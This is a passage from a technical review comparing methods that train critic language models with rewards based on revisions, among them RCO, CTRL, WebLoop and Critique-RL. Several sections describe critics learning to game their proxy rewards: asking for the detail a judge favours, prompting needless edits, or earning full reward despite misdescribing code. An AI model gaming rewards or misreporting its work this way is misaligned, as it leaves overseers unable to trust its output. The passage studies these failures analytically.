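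Three doctoral students compared the LLaMA-3-8B critic trained with RCO against three other critics on 200 answers, 40 from each of five tasks. They first chose between two critiques of the same answer, then between the revisions LLaMA-2-7B-Chat wrote from those critiques. The margin in the table is the percentage of comparisons RCO won minus the percentage it lost.

| Rival critic | RCO's margin on critiques | RCO's margin on revisions |
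|---|---|---|
| DPCO | +8.5 | +20.5 |
| Untrained LLaMA-3-8B | +31.0 | +22.5 |
| Untrained LLaMA-3-70B | +50.5 | +19.5 |

(The published breakdown by task names the critics after their losses, with "+MSE" for RCO and "+DPO" for DPCO.)

RCO won every comparison, but raters' opinions of the rivals' critiques did not predict how well the rivals' revisions would do. Raters preferred RCO's critiques to DPCO's by 8.5 points and to the 70-billion-parameter model's by 50.5, a difference far too large to be luck. Yet all three rivals' revisions lost to RCO's by about the same amount. With 200 answers, each margin could be off by about 11 points either way, so the three margins on revisions are indistinguishable.

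Any two raters also gave the same verdict more often when comparing revisions (74% to 80% of pairs) than when comparing critiques (59% to 63%). This supports judging revisions, since a training signal that careful readers disagree about will be noisier. The higher agreement might also mean that differences between critiques are subtler, or that people have more practice at judging answers.

Raters gave a main reason for each choice between a DPCO critique, from a model trained on critique preferences, and an RCO critique, from a model trained on revisions. When they preferred the DPCO critique, the most common reason was that it was more thorough (44%). When they preferred the RCO critique, the reason was more constructive advice in 41% of cases and greater accuracy in 30%.

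One question asked what material a steel rocking chair is made of. The actor first answered that steel is a structural element for making chairs. The DPCO critic objected that this lacked evidence and suggested citing academic studies, which looks like good advice to someone reading only the critique. But the actor had no studies to cite, and its revision attributed a claim about rocking chairs to an unnamed paper in the *Journal of Materials Science*. The RCO critic told the actor to state that the chair is made of steel, and the revision did so. It also discussed welding and brazing, because the critic had asked for details of the manufacturing process. The judge's instructions for question answering count depth and detail as merits, so a critic trained on the judge's verdicts will learn to ask for them.

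In the koldskål example, the DPCO critic wrongly described the dish as a sour soup with pickled vegetables, and the actor wrote a recipe for buttermilk and eggs with pickled cabbage and carrots. The RCO critic called it a cold sour milk dish, and the actor's revision was a sweet dessert with vanilla and fruit, which is much closer to the real dish. A reward from revisions can discourage this kind of mistake, but only if the judge knows enough about Danish food to reject the soup.

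The human ratings for individual tasks are less reliable, since each task had only 40 answers, and the dialogue ratings seem to conflict with the automatic scores. In dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the revision to the first answer 87% of the time with RCO and 69% with DPCO, but the human raters preferred DPCO's revisions in 42.5% of cases and RCO's in 35%. That difference is only three answers and could easily be chance, and the human test also used only one actor and different prompts. In code, the raters preferred RCO's revisions by 52.5 points, far more than the difference in MBPP accuracy would suggest.

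### How much a critique adds to a second attempt

Only part of RCO's utility of 84.3 comes from its critiques, because actors often improve their answers when they simply get another chance. Revision without a critique scored 72.6. Compared with that baseline, the untrained LLaMA-3-8B critic added 3.2 points, DPCO 0.3 and RCO 11.7. Two of the five untrained critics, Auto-J and LLaMA-2-7B, scored two or three points below the baseline, and UltraCM scored nine points below it. GPT-4's ratings of the answers on a scale from 1 to 10 show the same pattern. First answers averaged 5.25, revisions without a critique 5.97 and revisions with RCO's critiques 6.62, so just over half of the improvement came from the second attempt.

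This matters less in training than in evaluation, because the benefit of a second attempt is the same for all four critiques of an answer, and RCO's targets depend only on the differences between the critiques' utilities. It does cause trouble when the actor nearly always improves by itself, because all four utilities are then close to 1 and differ mostly by chance.

The share that the critic can claim also depends on the actor. These are the utilities for the LLaMA-3-8B critic, separated by the model that wrote and revised the answers:

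| Actor | No critique | Untrained | DPCO | RCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 58.7 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 82.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 71.4 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 86.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 72.2 | 78.2 | 67.9 | 85.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 73.2 | 71.0 | 71.9 | 78.4 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 87.5 | 79.4 | 82.2 | 89.1 |

RCO's critiques added 24 points for the weakest actor and fewer than two for the strongest. LLaMA-3-70B improved on its own first answer 87.5% of the time without help. Critiques from the RCO versions of all five critics raised that rate, while critiques from the untrained and DPCO versions lowered it.

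Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a smaller model's feedback improves a larger one. The evidence is modest. With the 70-billion-parameter actor, RCO beat no critique by 1.6 to 6.1 points, depending on the critic. LLaMA-3-8B, the best critic overall, had the smallest lead, and LLaMA-2-13B had the largest, although its critiques were less useful to most of the other actors.

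### How good the judge has to be

The quality of RCO's reward depends on the quality of the comparisons used to compute it, so Yu and colleagues retrained the LLaMA-3-8B critic with five other judges. GPT-4 again scored the results. RewardBench accuracy measures how often each judge picks the better of two answers, and guessing would score about 50%.

| Judge during training | RewardBench accuracy | Critic's utility after RCO |
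|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.1% | 84.3 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 90.1% | 83.6 |
| The untrained critic itself | 69.7% | 82.6 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 89.3% | 81.5 |
| PairRM | 54.2% | 77.5 |

(The Skywork figure is the average of its five task scores. The published total is 83.9, which doesn't match them.)

Beyond a moderate level, a more accurate judge did not produce a better critic. The two most accurate judges produced the third- and fifth-best critics. The untrained LLaMA-3-8B, judging revisions based on its own critiques, did nearly as well as GPT-4o. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit of RCO without a stronger model, although the judge still had reference answers for the mathematics problems.

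Even when the judge was PairRM, which is barely better than guessing on RewardBench, the trained critic scored higher than the untrained one. Perhaps judging a revision against its first draft is easier than the comparisons in RewardBench. Random errors may also average out over 8,000 answers, in which case a judge's consistent biases would do more harm than its occasional mistakes. Yu and colleagues did not repeat DPCO with other judges, so it's unclear whether critique preferences need a better judge than answer preferences do.

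### What else differed between the two methods

DPCO differs from RCO in what the judge reads, but also in the loss and the data. Yu and colleagues tried to keep the amount of judging equal. By their count, each answer takes 40 judgments under RCO and eight under DPCO, so they gave DPCO five times as many answers. But their count for DPCO looks too high, because two pairs per answer, each judged in both orders, come to four judgments. That would mean DPCO had only half as many judgments as RCO in total. To equalise the number of training steps, they made one pass over DPCO's data and five over RCO's. After removing inconsistent verdicts, they had 56,535 pairs for each critic.

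The amount of judging is unlikely to explain the lead over DPCO. In another experiment, they retrained two critics with fewer critiques per answer and fewer revisions per critique. The smallest version used two critiques per answer and one revision per critique, which required only four judgments per answer, a tenth of the usual number. The LLaMA-3-8B critic still reached a utility of 80.9, eight points above DPCO, and the LLaMA-2-7B critic reached 79.3, seven points above DPCO.

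In the same experiment, four critiques with one revision each gave LLaMA-3-8B a utility of 83.1, while two critiques with five revisions each gave 81.5 and required 2.5 times as many judgments. It was better to use extra computation to score more critiques than to score each one more precisely, probably because errors in individual scores average out over thousands of answers.

The influence of the loss is harder to rule out. Even the smallest version of RCO uses squared error, while DPCO uses DPO, which can leave the preferred critique less probable than before. Separating the two explanations would require training a critic with DPO on pairs of critiques ranked by their utility, which Yu and colleagues don't report doing. If that critic did as well as RCO, the advantage would come from judging revisions, but if it did no better than DPCO, the advantage would come from the loss.

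Kim and colleagues came closer to a fair test, in creative writing. They trained three critics from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the same algorithm, GRPO, and the same judge model, changing only the reward. One critic earned its reward from a rating of the critique, another from a comparison of the revision with the first answer, much as in RCO, and the third from a combination of the two. Although the judge rated critiques individually, the ratings worked much like preferences between pairs, because GRPO compares each rating with those of other critiques of the same answer.

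The actor was another copy of Qwen3-8B. Its first answers averaged 72.33 on WritingBench, a benchmark that scores writing out of 100, and these were the gains after one revision:

| Critique used for the revision | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| From the critic rewarded for its critiques | +1.90 |
| From the critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 |
| From the critic with the combined reward | +2.78 |

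Judging revisions still beat judging critiques, but by only 0.21 points. Compared with revising without a critique, the critic trained on ratings achieved about four fifths of the gain of the critic trained on revisions. In Yu and colleagues' test with LLaMA-3-8B, DPCO had achieved almost none of the gain from training on revisions.

Kim and colleagues then used each critic's revisions to train the actor and tested it on three benchmarks. The critic rewarded for better revisions produced the higher-scoring actor on WritingBench, by 75.6 to 75.2, and on a benchmark of research reports, by even smaller margins. On the creative part of HelloBench, a test of long-form writing, the critic rewarded for its critiques produced the higher-scoring actor, by 49.8 to 45.1, but those scores varied by several points between runs.

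The two projects used different tasks, models and judges, so their results can't tell us how much of RCO's lead came from its loss function. Readers can also easily recognise good advice about writing, whereas a critique of a mathematical solution may look sound but contain a wrong step that only becomes obvious when the actor follows it. Mathematics is one of the tasks where RCO's lead over DPCO was largest.

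## What changes when the revised answer can be checked by running it?

When the answer is a program, a computer can run the revision against a set of tests, so the critic's reward no longer depends on a judge model's rating. The best-known example is CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning), which Xie and colleagues developed for programming problems. It followed two projects from 2023 that rewarded feedback based on what another model did with it.

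### The first critics rewarded for results

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, trained a critic with 770 million parameters to help GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size. They left GPT-3 unchanged. The tasks were summarising passages, correcting plans for everyday activities and sorting words alphabetically. The critic first learned to imitate example critiques. PPO then rewarded it according to how closely GPT-3's revision matched a reference answer. For word lists, the reward was

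1 − (number of word edits needed to reach the sorted list) / (length of the longer list)

A four-word list with one word missing would score 0.75.

GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly on its first attempt. After critiques from a critic trained only by imitation, accuracy fell to 38.9%, probably because the critic's training examples described artificial errors unlike GPT-3's own. Training the critic with reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 66.1%, but the fixed instruction "Improve the answer." achieved 65.9%, a difference of about two lists in a test set of 1,000. Exact descriptions of the errors raised accuracy to 75.9%, so GPT-3 was able to benefit from better critiques. In summarisation, the trained critic's feedback was often repetitive or generic, such as "The answer is wrong, it is wrong and should be fixed."

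Yao, Heinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Retroformer*, applied the idea to agents that search Wikipedia, shop online or carry out household tasks in a text simulation. After a failed attempt, a critic with 7 billion parameters wrote a reflection on what had gone wrong, and the agent tried again. The reflection's rating was

score on the next attempt − score on the failed attempt

For each failure, the critic wrote two reflections and the agent tried again with each. The reflection that led to the higher score became the preferred one in the data for training a reward model, and PPO then trained the critic against that reward model. CriticGPT was trained the same way, except that its preferences came from contractors instead of an agent's results.

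Retrying with feedback helped much more on household tasks than on shopping. GPT-3 completed 63% of the household tasks on its first attempt. One retry raised this to 77% with Reflexion, an earlier method in which an untrained model writes the reflections, and to 98% with the trained critic. In the shopping task, the agent started at 33% and after four retries reached 35% with Reflexion and 36% with the trained critic. Yao and colleagues suggest that shopping requires more exploration and more precise searches, and that verbal feedback does little to help with either.

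These critics wrote reflections only after the agent had failed, so they never had to judge whether an attempt was right and couldn't persuade the agent to abandon a successful one. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) does the same with a single model that reflects on its own failures, and when the second attempt succeeds, it rewards only the words of the reflection. These methods need a checker whenever they are used, while CTRL needs one only during training.

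### How CTRL trains a critic for code

CTRL's critic and actor both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. Xie and colleagues froze the actor and trained the critic on 18,820 problems that came with tests. The critic reads the problem and the program, then writes an analysis, some suggestions and a verdict. Xie and colleagues instructed it not to provide a solution directly.

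An untrained critic rarely writes a critique that leads to a working program, so reinforcement learning would have few successes to learn from at first. Xie and colleagues therefore began by giving the critic hints from the test results:

- If the program passed every test, the hint recommended brief, positive feedback.
- If it failed every test, the hint recommended asking for a fresh start.
- If it passed some tests, the hint gave a failing input, the expected output and the actual output.
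- If it crashed, the hint gave the error message and the code that caused it.

The model saw the hint while writing its critique but was told not to mention it, and the researchers discarded critiques that mentioned it. They then fine-tuned the model to write the same critiques without the hints. This teaches the critic to find from the code alone what it previously needed the test results to find.

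In the second stage, the critic writes eight critiques of each program, and the actor writes one revision for each critique. GRPO updates the critic using a reward of 1 if the revision passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. With four initial programs per problem, one pass through the data takes about 600,000 revisions, and the researchers made two passes.

#### Why the reward is so noisy

The critic samples a critique, and the actor then samples a revision, so chance enters twice. Let *u* be the probability that a revision written with a given critique passes the tests. Then

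variance of the reward = variance of *u* between critiques + average of *u* × (1 − *u*)

The first term reflects real differences between critiques, and the second is the actor's luck. Suppose half the critiques give the actor a 30% chance of success and the other half give it 10%. The total variance is 0.16, of which only 0.01 comes from the critiques. Luck accounts for the other 94% of the variance in rewards, even though the better critiques are three times as effective.

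Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, but its value network made unstable predictions. They attribute this to the difficulty of telling whether a critique's accuracy, completeness or constructiveness led to the reward, since the three work together. They switched to GRPO, which has no value network.

GRPO gets no signal when all eight revisions earn the same reward, and on hard problems all eight often fail. If each revision has a 5% chance of passing, all eight fail in about two thirds of groups. At a 1% chance, all eight fail in 92% of groups. The critiques in such a group all get the same reward, even if some are perceptive and others are absurd.

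Scoring the critique can provide a signal in these cases. *SCOPE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined such a score with a reward from running the revised program. Its critic, which began as a model for writing formal mathematical proofs, lists the conditions a program must meet and the ones the draft violates. In one problem, a program meant to count the three-digit even numbers that a set of digits could form wrongly included 022. The critic identified the violated condition, so the actor only had to rule out a leading zero. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the actor solved 20.6% alone, 36.6% with Reflexion and 39.4% with this critic. Reflexion used a different model to write its feedback, so the reward may not explain the whole difference between Reflexion and *SCOPE*.

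### What CTRL's critiques achieved

Xie and colleagues' hardest test was CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. The actor solved 7.88% of them on its first attempt. These are the results after one revision:

| Feedback for the revision | Pass rate | Repaired, share of all problems | Broken, share of all problems | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 2.5% | 23% |
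| Raw test results, no critique | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% | 2.6% | 17% |
| Untrained critic with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% | 4.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o as critic | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% | 5.3% | 26% |
| CTRL after fine-tuning only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 3.8% | 38% |
| CTRL after both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 5.1% | 11% |

The paper does not report the last two columns. Its figures are shares of all problems (7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76), so the fix rate is 4.73% divided by the 92.12% of programs that were initially wrong, and the break rate is 0.85% divided by the 7.88% that were initially right.

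CTRL did better than GPT-4o only because its critiques broke fewer correct programs. GPT-4o's critiques repaired slightly more incorrect ones. The counts are small. The published percentages fit 165 problems attempted five times each, which would mean that 65 of the first programs were correct, and that GPT-4o's critiques broke 17 of them and CTRL's broke seven.

The table also shows that fine-tuning on the hinted critiques helped the actor repair more programs but led it to break more too, and the pass rate was no better than with the untrained critic. Reinforcement learning then cut the breakages by almost three quarters. The finished critic, which saw no test results, matched the pass rate of the untrained critic that did see them.

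Better verdicts don't seem to explain the fall in breakages. Xie and colleagues measured how well the critic told right programs from wrong ones, using an F1 score averaged over the two groups. Fine-tuning raised the score from 61.2 to 68.6, but breakages went up. Breakages fell with reinforcement learning, even though the score rose only to 69.1. The critic may have learned to give advice that did less damage when its verdict was wrong. Its verdicts were also useful outside programming. On JudgeBench, which covers general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, it picked the better of two GPT-4o answers 64.3% of the time, which was competitive with much stronger models.

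Although training involved only one revision per program, further rounds helped. With the trained critic, the pass rate on CodeContests reached 14.18% after two rounds, 15.15% after three and 16.24% after five. Five rounds with GPT-4o as critic gave 12.48%, and five with the untrained critic gave 9.21%. The trained critic's gains shrank with each round.

Easier problems left less room for improvement. The actor solved 77.8% of MBPP+, a set of basic Python exercises, unaided. One CTRL critique raised this to 78.8%. Five rounds with GPT-4o as critic lowered it to 74.6%, because the actor fixed incorrect programs for 4.3% of the exercises but broke correct ones for 7.6%. This is the base-rate problem that Reitich describes, in which a strong actor has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix.

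#### Helping a stronger actor

Xie and colleagues also used the critic with GPT-4o as the actor, a stronger model that it had never worked with in training.

| Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61% | 32.32% | 77.67% |
| Untrained Qwen | 20.24% | 35.36% | 76.67% |
| GPT-4o itself | 20.97% | 34.82% | 77.41% |
| CTRL | 23.03% | 33.39% | 77.83% |
| CTRL, five rounds | 25.45% | 34.11% | 77.94% |

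On CodeContests, the weaker model's critiques clearly helped the stronger model, GPT-4o, while GPT-4o's own critiques hardly did. But on LiveCodeBench, CTRL did worse than both the untrained version of the same critic and GPT-4o itself, even after five rounds. Xie and colleagues don't explain this. The percentages are consistent with 560 attempts, so the untrained critic's two-point lead would be 11 programs, which could be luck, but training still gave no visible benefit there. The claim that a weak critic can guide a strong programmer therefore rests mainly on the CodeContests results.

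#### Does the critic need to be as large as the actor?

Before training anything, Xie and colleagues paired actors and critics of three sizes on CodeContests and let the critics see the test results. The figures are relative changes in the number of problems solved, so an increase from 10 problems to 15 is +50%.

| Actor | 7B critic | 14B critic | 32B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −33% | +22% | −11% |
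| 14B | −9% | −9% | +9% |
| 32B | 0% | +30% | +50% |

They chose a 32B critic because they concluded that critics weaker than their actors usually make the results worse. The table doesn't show that, since the three pairs with a smaller critic had one loss, one tie and one gain of 30%. The size of the actor appears to matter at least as much, since the largest actor gained 27% on average and the smallest lost 7%. But this is also uncertain, because the samples seem to be small. Each actor's figures are all multiples of one fraction (a ninth, a tenth or an eleventh), which suggests that each solved only about ten problems at first. The gain of 50% would then be five problems.

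#### Slower programs and larger rewrites

Revising with CTRL's critiques also led the actor to write more programs that ran out of time. With Qwen as the actor on LiveCodeBench, the share that timed out rose from 10.5% of first programs to 16.6% of revised ones, whereas it fell to 8.9% after revision with GPT-4o's critiques. A higher pass rate doesn't guarantee the quality of the programs that time out, though Xie and colleagues describe the revised programs as more comprehensive and say that their quality is guaranteed.

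One example from the CTRL paper suggests a simpler reason for the delays. The task was to count the stretches of a string of zeros and ones that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The first program did this in two quick sweeps, one for each condition, but it double-counted stretches that met both. Subtracting the overlap would have fixed it. CTRL's critique mentioned the overlap but recommended checking every stretch with nested loops, which is easy to get right but slow on long strings. The reward is the same for any program that passes, so it doesn't steer the critic toward faster solutions unless the tests have strict time limits.

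CTRL's critiques also led to more drastic revisions. On a scale where 1 means identical code, the average similarity between first and revised programs was 0.31 with CTRL's critiques and 0.48 with the untrained critic's. Large rewrites make sense when the whole approach is wrong, as it often is in competitive programming, but a programmer who maintains a large codebase would usually prefer a small correction.

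### WebLoop: critiques of web pages

A web page can meet some of its requirements and fail others, so its reward can be more detailed than pass or fail. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a reward in WebLoop, which trains one model to write, criticise and revise a page. The critic's reward has one part for diagnosis and one for results, an idea taken from Xi and colleagues' Critique-RL.

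They built 2,880 tasks, each with about 12 requirements and 28 automatic checks. In a poll, for example, the page should hide the results until the user has voted. A browser carries out the clicks and entries and records what happens. The page's reward is

0.50 × share of valid transitions + 0.25 × explicit requirements met + 0.25 × implicit requirements met

A transition is a change in the page's state, such as from an open poll to a completed vote. Implicit requirements are what the user would expect without asking, such as sensible behaviour after an empty entry.

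For each task, the model writes three pages, and training continues with the one whose reward is in the middle, leaving out any that are already perfect. The model writes three critiques of that page and three revisions for each critique. The critic reads only the requirements and the source code, and marks each explicit requirement as met or broken. Its diagnosis score is

*D* = share of broken requirements it marks as broken + share of met requirements it marks as met − 1

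A critic that calls everything broken gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the score doesn't reward constant complaining. This matters because the critic is instructed to assume that every requirement is broken until the code proves otherwise, and the reviser is instructed to delete and rewrite every feature the critic flags.

The score for results is

*H* = average reward of the three revisions − reward of the page before revision

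The critic trains on *D* alone for the first 15 updates and on *H* + 0.2*D* after that. Suppose a page scores 0.40 and its revisions score 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, so *H* is 0.10. If the critic correctly marked one of two broken requirements and three of four working ones, *D* is 0.25 and the combined reward is 0.15. Subtracting the original page's score makes *H* easier to read but doesn't affect training, because GRPO compares only critiques of the same page.

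#### Was it the critique that helped?

Meng and colleagues compared several critic rewards with the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. WebRise uses the same kind of browser checks as the training, while WebGen-Bench uses a separate evaluation and gives half credit for partial success. The scores are for revised pages, except in the first row.

| Training | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
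| None, first page | 30.2 | 23.5 |
| None, after critique and revision | 32.8 | 31.1 |
| Diagnosis only (*D*) | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Results only (*H*) | 38.0 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| *D* first, then both | 41.5 | 38.9 |

Neither reward alone was best on both benchmarks, and combining them helped only when the critic learned to diagnose first. This fits Xi and colleagues' finding that rewarding results alone does little to improve a critic's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. However, the differences on WebRise are only a few points, and Meng and colleagues report a single score for each version.

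On WebRise, most of the improvement over the untrained model appeared in the first page, before any critique. After training, the first page scored 39.1, and one round of critique and revision added 2.4 points. Meng and colleagues also trained the model to write and revise pages without any critique. That version scored 40.0 on WebRise, only 1.5 points below the full method, but 26.7 on WebGen-Bench, 12 points below. The critiques therefore seem to matter much more on WebGen-Bench, which is less like the training.

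The paper also compares WebLoop with a version of Critique-RL, which scored 33.8 and 28.5. This comparison is weak evidence about the critics, because WebLoop also trains the actor to write better pages, while Critique-RL keeps it frozen.

Some cases show why *D* and *H* are both useful. Two critiques of a petition page correctly reported that signing didn't work, and both had a *D* of 0.75. Only one noticed that the code confused opening the petition with signing it. The model carried out both suggestions, but only the revision that separated the two actions worked. In another case, two critiques asked for the same missing connection between a button and its function, but one of the revisions left it out. The model's failure would lower that critique's *H*, although averaging over three revisions makes this less likely.

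### What tests leave out

Running the revised answer to check it avoids several problems with judge models. The critic can't get a higher reward by asking for the kind of detail a judge model favors, as RCO's critic did with the steel chair. The reward also doesn't depend on a judge model's knowledge of the subject, and the developer doesn't need a stronger model to act as judge.

But running every answer can take a lot of compute. WebLoop runs 12 pages in a browser for every task in every update. Gandhi and colleagues used a judge's ratings instead, and their critics still raised the share of issues resolved by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points over agents without a critic.

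The tests can also be wrong or incomplete. On 300 interactions with web pages, WebLoop's automatic checks agreed with two human reviewers 88% and 90% of the time, and the reviewers agreed with each other 92% of the time. That is good, but the mistaken checks also affect a critic's rewards during training. Missing tests are harder to notice. The program that opened files in any directory whose name began with "/safedir" would pass every test that didn't use a similar name. If no test used one, a refinement-based reward would give the critic nothing for finding the security hole.

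Tests also do little to detect unnecessary changes. *PreciseCoder* (2026) trained a small model to repair programs and rewarded it only for passing tests. The model learned to edit more lines, and its pass rate rose and fell with the number of lines it changed. Given 200 programs without bugs, it left 30.8% unchanged at the start of training and only 20.5% by the end. This model was an actor, not a critic, and unlike CTRL's critic, it never saw a correct program in training. But a critic with the same reward has a similar incentive to recommend more changes than the program needs. The benchmark Gandhi and colleagues used guards against part of this problem with a second set of tests for features that already worked.

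Testing the revision doesn't check whether the critique was true. In one of WebLoop's cases, the critic wrongly reported that users couldn't select messages on a page. The revision made a harmless change to a hidden checkbox, and everything still worked. The false report lowers *D*, but a reward based only on the revision wouldn't penalise it.

A CTRL critique made a different kind of error by misdescribing the actor's program. The task was to check whether every odd position in a list held an odd number, but the program added up some of the list's elements. The critique wrongly described it as comparing each number's parity with that of its position, then correctly advised checking the odd positions directly. An actor that followed this advice would pass the tests, and the critic would earn the full reward despite its false description of the code.

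## What goes wrong when only the revised answer is rewarded?

A critic rewarded only for the revised answer can go wrong in two ways. It can learn to give better advice without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones, so it fails to flag errors or persuades the actor to change right answers. It can also solve the problem itself and tell the actor what to write. Xi and colleagues documented the first problem in their Critique-RL work, and the clearest measurements of the second come from models trained as tutors.

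### Cautious and aggressive critics

Xi and colleagues first experimented on GSM8K's arithmetic word problems, with an actor and a critic that both started as Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They taught the actor to solve problems and to follow critiques faithfully, then froze it. The critic learned by imitation from critiques that had led to right revisions. Reinforcement learning followed, with one of three rewards:

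- The final-answer reward is 1 if the revision is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- The change reward is the final-answer reward minus the same score for the first answer.
- The weighted reward is 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one, and 0 whenever the revision is wrong.

| First answer | Revision | Final-answer reward | Change reward | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
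| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Accuracy after revision was disappointing with all three rewards. The final-answer and change rewards made critics too cautious. The actor broke fewer right answers, but its fix rate barely improved because the critics mostly encouraged it to keep its original answers. The weighted reward made critics too aggressive. The actor fixed more wrong answers, but its break rate did not fall much.

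Xi and colleagues then looked at the critic's verdicts on right and wrong first answers separately. Each reward improved the critic's judgment of one group and worsened its judgment of the other. CTRL's results on code fit this pattern, since training on the final-answer reward sharply reduced how often revision broke a right answer but left the critic's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones almost unchanged.

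### Why two of the rewards are equivalent

It is no coincidence that the final-answer and change rewards produced similar critics. Let π(*c*) be the probability that the critic writes critique *c* about a given first answer. Reinforcement learning moves the critic's parameters in the direction

average of [reward × ∇log π(*c*)]

where ∇log π(*c*) is the direction that makes critique *c* more probable, and the average runs over the critiques the critic writes. The change reward is the final-answer reward minus *R*₀, which is 1 if the first answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. *R*₀ is the same whatever the critic writes, so it only adds −*R*₀ times the average of ∇log π(*c*). That average is zero:

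Σ π(*c*) × ∇log π(*c*) = Σ ∇π(*c*) = ∇ Σ π(*c*) = ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible critiques always add up to 1. Subtracting *R*₀ can make the updates more or less noisy, but it does not change their average.

The weighted reward is different because it multiplies instead of subtracting. It equals the final-answer reward when the first answer was wrong, and a fifth of it when the first answer was right. One fix is therefore worth as much as five avoided breakages. Critics A and B, the imaginary critics from the start of this report, show the effect. Out of 100 answers, critic A led to 10 fixes and 3 breakages, and critic B to 16 fixes and 12 breakages. Their average final-answer rewards are simply their final accuracies, 0.67 and 0.64. Their average weighted rewards are

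critic A: (10 × 1 + 57 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.214

critic B: (16 × 1 + 48 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.256

so training would favour critic B, which leaves the actor with fewer right answers.

The GRPO algorithm cancels the weights when every critique in a group concerns the same first answer, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rewards of 0.2 and 0 then give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Xi and colleagues based Critique-RL on RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other samples but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the weights keep their effect.

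The final-answer reward has no such bias, since its average is exactly the accuracy the developer wants to improve. It produces cautious critics because caution is the best policy for a critic that can't yet tell right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, 34% of the actor's first answers were wrong. Suppose the actor keeps any answer the critic calls correct, and when the critic calls answers incorrect, the actor fixes 30% of the wrong ones and breaks 20% of the right ones. A critic that called every answer incorrect would gain 0.34 × 0.30 = 0.10 from fixes and lose 0.66 × 0.20 = 0.13 from breakages, so it would do better to call every answer correct. Under the weighted reward, the loss from breakages shrinks to 0.03, and it would do better to call every answer incorrect. Under either reward, the critic judges one group of answers, the right ones or the wrong ones, well and the other badly.

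Learning to tell correct answers from wrong ones would raise both rewards, but neither reward does much to help the critic learn this. When the critic correctly judges an answer to be wrong, the reward increases only if the actor then fixes the answer, and chance variation in the actor's revisions can easily hide the effect of that judgment.

### Training the verdict first

Critique-RL's remedy is to reward the verdict directly. In the first stage, the critic judges each step of the answer and then the answer as a whole, and earns 1 if its overall verdict is right. The actor writes no revision at this point, so its luck plays no part. In the second stage, the critic maximises

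final-answer reward + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is right) − β₂ × (KL divergence from the first-stage critic)

The second term keeps rewarding good verdicts, and the third discourages the critic from drifting away from what it learned in the first stage. (Xi and colleagues give β₁ as 0.2 in their main description and 0.9 in their sensitivity tests.)

They trained on three mathematics datasets: GSM8K, MATH (harder competition problems), and AQuA (multiple choice). The table below shows accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B as both actor and critic, measured after revision except in the first row.

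| Critic | MATH accuracy | MATH discrimination | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K discrimination | AQuA accuracy | AQuA discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | – | 63.4% | – |
| Fine-tuned only | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 79.4% | 59.4% | 68.7% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 65.0% | 71.7% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% | 65.7% | 78.1% |

On MATH, Critique-RL scored 4.5 points higher than CTRL in accuracy and almost 14 points higher in discrimination. Training with the final-answer reward had improved little on imitation there. Another baseline, STaR, repeatedly fine-tunes the critic on those of its own critiques that led to correct revisions. It reached 54.1%, slightly more than CTRL. On AQuA, Critique-RL's lead over CTRL in accuracy is only two questions out of 254. The baseline without a critic gives the actor only one attempt, so the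 gains over it include any improvement the actor would have made by simply trying again.

Xi and colleagues also ran a version in which a checker decided which answers were wrong, so the critic only had to give advice. All the critics did better with this help, and Critique-RL still came first, so better verdicts weren't its only benefit. Learning to find errors apparently also helped the critic explain them.

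The method can also work without a checker. For summaries of news articles, Xi and colleagues used a reward model's scores. They rewarded the critic for predicting the first summary's score, then for raising the revision's score. Training cut the critic's average prediction error from 2.77 points to 0.98. Revised summaries gained 1.12 points with the trained critic's critiques, compared with 0.25 with the untrained model's.

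#### What the ablations show

Xi and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method with the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Version | MATH accuracy | MATH discrimination | AQuA accuracy | AQuA discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 46.5% | 62.0% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Both, without the verdict reward and KL term in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
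| Both, with the change reward in the second | 48.2% | 82.6% | 53.9% | 68.4% |
| Both, with the weighted reward in the second | 47.7% | 82.0% | 54.7% | 68.4% |
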